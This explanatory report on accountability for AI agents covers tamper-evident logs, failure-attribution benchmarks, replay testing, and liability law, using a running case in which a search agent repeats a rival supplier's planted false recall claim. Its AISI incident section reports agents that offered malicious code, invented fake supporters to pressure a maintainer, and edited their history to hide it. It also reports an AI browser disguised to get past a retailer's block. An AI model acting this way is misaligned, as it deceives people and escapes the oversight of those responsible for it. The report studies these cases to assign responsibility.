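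Even without the contents, the times and tool names in a log can show how often the clinic orders supplies and from whom. The operator could limit access to these details and delete contents on a schedule, subject to any legal duty to keep them. If it deleted the copy of A's page after 30 days and B complained after 60, the remaining hash would prove only that the firm had once stored something. The operator might therefore keep pages that influenced a purchase longer than pages the agent merely opened.

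### When signatures grow old

Some records have to last for decades, and in that time somebody may learn to forge the signatures on them. A forger could then produce a recall notice dated 2026 that appears to be signed by supplier B.

This risk became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic and seven other companies had supported the US government's call for everyone to make the same move quickly (Anthropic,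 *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

Post-quantum signature schemes can still have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens one such scheme, HAWK, although no production system was affected. A log that has to last therefore needs a way to change algorithms more than once. Mih's current format requires Ed25519 signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could forge, but his draft also covers re-anchoring old records under new algorithms.

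A log can preserve the value of an old signature if it shows that the signature existed before anyone could forge it. Suppose B signs a notice in 2026, a transparency service logs it that day, and the signature scheme is broken in 2030. An auditor in 2031 can still rely on the notice if the log's hash function is still secure and independent witnesses kept the log's root hash from that day in 2026. But it is hard to know when forgery became possible, because someone could have found the weakness before it was announced.

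Log operators should have their existing roots signed again with a post-quantum algorithm while the old signatures are still credible. Once the old signature algorithm is broken, a new signature on an old record shows only that the record existed on the day of the new signature, and it could have been forged before then.

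## Finding the step and the party responsible for a harm

With a complete and unaltered log, an investigator can reconstruct the filter order step by step. The investigator must still work out which step caused the clinic's $280 loss and who must repay it. The two questions can have different answers, because the step that is easiest to fix may belong to someone who owes the clinic nothing.

### Naming an agent and a step

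Automated failure attribution takes the trace of a failed run and returns the name of one agent and the number of one step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs in which several agents worked together on a question. A program assembled the teams for 126 runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

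The benchmark looks for the decisive error. Suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it and let the later steps adjust. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, the mistake is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, the benchmark counts only the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion, so the benchmark's answers are partly a matter of opinion.

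Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or had it narrow the log down by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

MAST, another benchmark from 2025, by Mert Cemri and colleagues, sorts failures into 14 kinds, grouped under poor system design, poor coordination between agents and weak checking of results. TRAIL, also from 2025, by Darshan Deshpande and colleagues, has 148 traces in which people marked the errors. A model has to find each error and name its kind, and the best model at the time did both for about 11% of the errors.

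Newer methods do much better on Who&When, mainly because they trace how an error affects later steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which earlier outputs each step used. The model then lists suspicious steps, follows their effects forward and compares the candidates. In one run, a web agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in the table at step 16, and the team gave the wrong total at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error, though someone who saw only the answer might blame step 19.

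EMFA (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*) also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error at the points where one step uses information from another.

| Method | Language model | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
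|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 58 by hand-designed team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 126 by assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | Jev | 58 by hand-designed team | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE | Jev | 126 by assembled teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |

The methods used different models, so the table is not a fair ranking. On the hand-designed team's runs, some of which have more than 100 steps, each method is far better at identifying the responsible agent than the step.

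Scores are higher on a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which gave 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. On samples of these, DeFA named the right agent in 85.4% of cases and the right step in 80.3%. But inserted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones. BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, but in only 31.0% of those that failed naturally. Guo and colleagues also found that leftover data in the files revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, and they removed it before testing.

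BLADE fits the filter order well because it has a category for what the search agent did, adopting a source's claim without verifying it. Adding such findings to a plain map of dependencies raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues tested it. The gain is modest, but running BLADE on all 1,228 test runs cost only about $1.90.

These methods can help an engineer decide where to look first, but they are not accurate enough to decide who should be held liable. The best method tested on all 184 natural failures identified the wrong agent in more than a quarter of them.

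### Replaying the order with one change

EMFA asks a model whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. Replay tests this by running the agents again:

1. The investigator restores the context, memory and files as they were just before the step.
2. The investigator replaces that step and changes nothing else.
3. The agents continue from there, using stored copies of web pages and a simulated ordering service so that nobody buys more filters.
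4. The investigator repeats the run many times with and without the change.

The effect of the change is then

effect = share of good outcomes with the change − share of good outcomes without it

Suppose the purchasing agent buys from B in 2 of 20 unchanged replays, and in 19 of 20 when the investigator deletes the recall claim. Deleting the claim raises the rate from 10% to 95%, an effect of 85 percentage points. The replays are much better evidence than a model's opinion, but they require records from the search firm and the same version of the agent's model, which the provider may have retired.

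Applied to the whole order, replay might give these results:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Delete A's claim from its page | The agent buys from B, and the clinic saves $280 |
| Have the search agent look up the recall with the regulator | The same, if the agents heed the answer |
| Have the purchasing agent look up the recall before it orders | The same, if it heeds the answer |
| Have the search agent report "A says that B has recalled its filter" | Uncertain, because models often believe a claim that names its source |
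| Show the manager both prices and the source of the claim | Uncertain, because she may approve the order anyway |

Each of the first three changes would have prevented the whole loss, so an investigator who charged the full $280 to every step that passed the test would collect $840. The test shows that the loss required both A's false claim and the absence of a check, but not how much of the loss to assign to each.

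The benchmark avoids this problem by choosing the earliest error, which is sensible for debugging but arbitrary for assigning blame. It also covers only the agents in the system. Supplier A lied on a web page but took no step in the run, so the benchmark's rule would pick the search agent instead.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose a second supplier had published the same false claim. Deleting either page would leave the other, so the agent would still rule out B and neither page would count as decisive. Courts have faced the same problem when two fires merge and burn down a house, and they generally treat each fire as a cause if it would have been enough by itself.

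### Causing, preventing and owing

The law does not make everyone who contributed to a loss pay for it. It also asks what each party owed to the person harmed, and whether that duty covers this kind of loss. In the filter order, these questions lead to different people. (A deployer is a company that puts an agent into service.)

| Party | Part in the loss | What it could have done | Most likely claim against it |
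|---|---|---|---|
| User (the clinic) | Set a goal and a limit, and asked for no check | Require approval or a recall check | It has to pay for the filters |
| Deployers (the purchasing agent's operator and the search firm) | Ran agents that accepted and repeated the claim | Check recalls, keep the source with the claim | Breach of contract or careless advice |
| Model developer | Trained a model that gives too little weight to who is speaking | Train and test for this, warn customers | Weak for a small financial loss |
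| Tool provider | Supplied the tool that fetched A's page | Little, if the tool returned the page correctly | Probably none |
| Supplier A | Published the false claim | Not publish it | Misrepresentation, false advertising |

A model developer may be able to prevent a harm without being liable for it. A better model might prevent this mistake in millions of orders, but the developer never dealt with the clinic and did not choose how the search firm would use the model. The search firm could have added a recall check in an afternoon.

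### Contracts that software makes

Under agency law, a person who acts for someone else binds them, as long as the person stays within the authority they were given. Software cannot be an agent in this legal sense because it is not a person, but courts usually reach a similar result by treating it as its user's tool. Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The clinic therefore can't refuse to pay supplier A merely because the manager never saw the order.

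The clinic could instead argue that A obtained the contract by misrepresentation. If that argument succeeded, the clinic could return the filters and recover its $1,920. A would probably answer that no sensible buyer takes one supplier's word about a rival's recall. It is also unclear whose belief counts when a program, not a person, acted on the claim.

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a customer's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority held that the contracts were binding. Because the program followed fixed rules, the judges asked what its programmer had known when he wrote it. That approach is hard to apply to the purchasing agent, since nobody wrote a rule that led it to supplier A.

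In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for incorrect information its chatbot gave a customer. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but another page of the airline's website said otherwise. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

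The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot answering a customer on the company's own website. It is most useful for assessing the search firm's position, since that firm also gave a customer wrong information through software. An important difference is that the search firm was repeating somebody else's lie, whereas Air Canada knew its own fare rules.

### Carelessness and defective products

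To win a negligence claim against the search firm, the clinic would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable firm would do, and so caused the loss. American courts sometimes assess the second point with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the loss × size of the loss

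Suppose a recall lookup costs 2 cents and, without it, one search in a thousand would repeat a false recall that costs the customer $280. The expected loss is 28 cents per search, so the firm should have made the lookup. The clinic would need evidence of how often the firm's reports are wrong, most of which is in the firm's records.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

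Courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, which is a harder obstacle. An exception for firms that supply information for a client to rely on in business may help the clinic, but it would not help supplier B, because the search firm did not write its report for B. B has a better claim against A. US federal law lets a company sue a competitor that misrepresents its goods in commercial advertising. B would not need to prove that A meant to deceive, but it would first have to discover the misrepresentation.

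Under product liability, unlike negligence, the injured person often doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a defective product caused the harm. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, property damage and loss of data, so a clinic that overpaid by $280 couldn't use it to recover the money.

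The result could be different if the agent had missed a genuine recall and a patient had become ill. The patient could sue the filter's manufacturer and perhaps the company that supplied the agent. Under the directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses. A company that kept no useful log might therefore be in a worse position than one whose log recorded a mistake.

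### Agents that do not say what they are

An injured party can bring any of these claims only if it knows whom to sue. The leading case about agents that do not identify themselves is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's browser, Comet, contains an assistant that can shop while logged in to a user's Amazon account. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as Google's Chrome browser. It also said that Perplexity had released a new version within 24 hours to get around a block. Amazon sued in November.

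In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon an order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping bots (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). Stays kept the order from taking effect while Perplexity appealed, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned it. In a law firm's note to clients, *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) call the ruling an early and influential guidepost for retailers.

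The main question in Amazon's case against Perplexity was who had accessed Amazon's computers, since the federal anti-hacking law punishes whoever does so without authorisation. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how Perplexity's shopping assistant works. The browser on the user's computer loads Amazon's page, and the assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

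The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, including tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. They also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for Perplexity's users, who might now face Amazon's claims themselves.

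Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a Meta assistant. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, but Meta says the assistant cannot see them.

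No court has yet decided in this dispute whether an agent must identify itself, but the August ruling makes the question more important for users. If the clinic's agent shopped through the manager's browser and broke supplier A's terms, supplier A could treat the breach as the clinic's own. Giving the agent a signed identity would not change that, but it would let supplier A set different terms for agents and show which orders those terms covered.

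### An account with nobody behind it

Amazon knew which company to sue, but the people affected by an agent's actions in July 2026 did not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity exercise. It had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

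The maintainer could examine the code and read what the accounts had written, but they named no real person, company or agent, and one program was posing as several supporters. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages and accounts that later agents used, so even an investigator who linked everything to one account could not have assumed that only one agent was responsible.

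AISI had the other half of the evidence in its own transcripts. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and matched the public activity to those transcripts. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users concerned. Outsiders could learn that AISI was responsible because it monitored its systems, kept records and chose to disclose them, which a criminal would not have done.

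Identifying the operator does not settle how to divide responsibility. AISI chose the open internet connection. It also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it could not solve them within the rules. AISI had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The developer had trained a model that did these things unprompted. Replay could measure how much each condition mattered, but not how much responsibility each organisation should bear.

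An identity requirement would have helped only if GitHub or the maintainer had refused unsigned contributions, because an agent that invents supporters has no reason to sign its work. In this case, the maintainer prevented the harm by judging the code itself.

### Duties to keep records and name someone

Some laws require the kind of records that made AISI's investigation possible. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and their providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but an ordinary order for air filters is very unlikely to qualify. The Act does not specifically require logs that show whether they have been altered.

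The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Government guidance covers more agents but is not legally binding by itself. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, tells organisations to set limits in advance on what an agent can do and to make named people responsible for it. In March, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do, just as they are for what their staff do, even if another company supplied the agent. A court could use such guidance as evidence of what a reasonable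 firm does, so a search firm that ignored it would find it harder to defend against a negligence claim.

### Strict liability

Even with good records, a $280 claim is hardly worth a lawsuit about what a reasonable search firm would have done. Under strict liability, the clinic would have to prove only that the firm's report caused its loss, and the firm would have to pay even if it had been careful.

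Supporters of strict liability argue that the party running the agent can best judge which checks are worth their cost, and that it will look for them if it bears every loss. Negligence gives it less reason to look, because once it has met the accepted standard, others bear the loss from any further harm, however many searches it sells. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 for strict liability for some harms from advanced AI, together with compulsory insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission proposed a milder law in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

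Critics object that strict liability would do the most harm to small firms and to volunteers who publish free software, since they can least afford a large claim. It might also make customers careless, because the clinic would have little reason to require a recall check if somebody else always paid. Lawmakers would have to decide who is strictly liable. If they chose the model developer, it would pay for choices it could not see, such as the search firm's decision to skip the lookup. The deployer is the better choice for an order like this one because it selects the model, writes the instructions and holds the logs, and it can seek a contribution from the developer or from supplier A.

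### Insurance and registration

Strict liability does little for the injured party if the liable firm has no money. Compulsory insurance can cover the loss, as it does for cars. An insurer can also charge less to firms that keep good records or that require approval for large orders. If one order in a thousand causes a $280 loss, the expected cost is 28 cents an order, before the insurer's expenses and profit.

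That calculation works if the losses are independent. An insurer that covers 100,000 orders would then expect about 100 losses, or $28,000. But if agents that share a model all accepted one false recall that affected 20,000 of those orders in a week, the losses would total $5.6 million. Insurers also have few past claims to help them estimate such events. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If cover became compulsory while insurers were withdrawing it, the insurers would in effect decide who may run an agent.

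Registration would link each agent to a known party before anything goes wrong. Its main weakness is that the people most likely to cause harm on purpose are the least likely to register truthfully. The public registry on Ethereum and related networks filled with placeholders and copies because nobody checked the entries. A verified register would be more useful, but it would cost more and carry the privacy risks of any permanent identity.

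In 2017 the European Parliament went further and asked the Commission to consider a legal status for the most advanced robots, so that they could owe damages themselves. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers could use such a status to avoid responsibility. Their objection applies to agents too, because the clinic could not collect damages from an agent that had its own legal status but no money.

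Registration and insurance are easiest to enforce where an agent needs something from a regulated business. A card network could refuse a $1,920 payment from an agent with no registered operator or proof of insurance, and supplier A would not have to check anything. That rule would not have helped the maintainer in July, because offering code to a free software project requires no payment.
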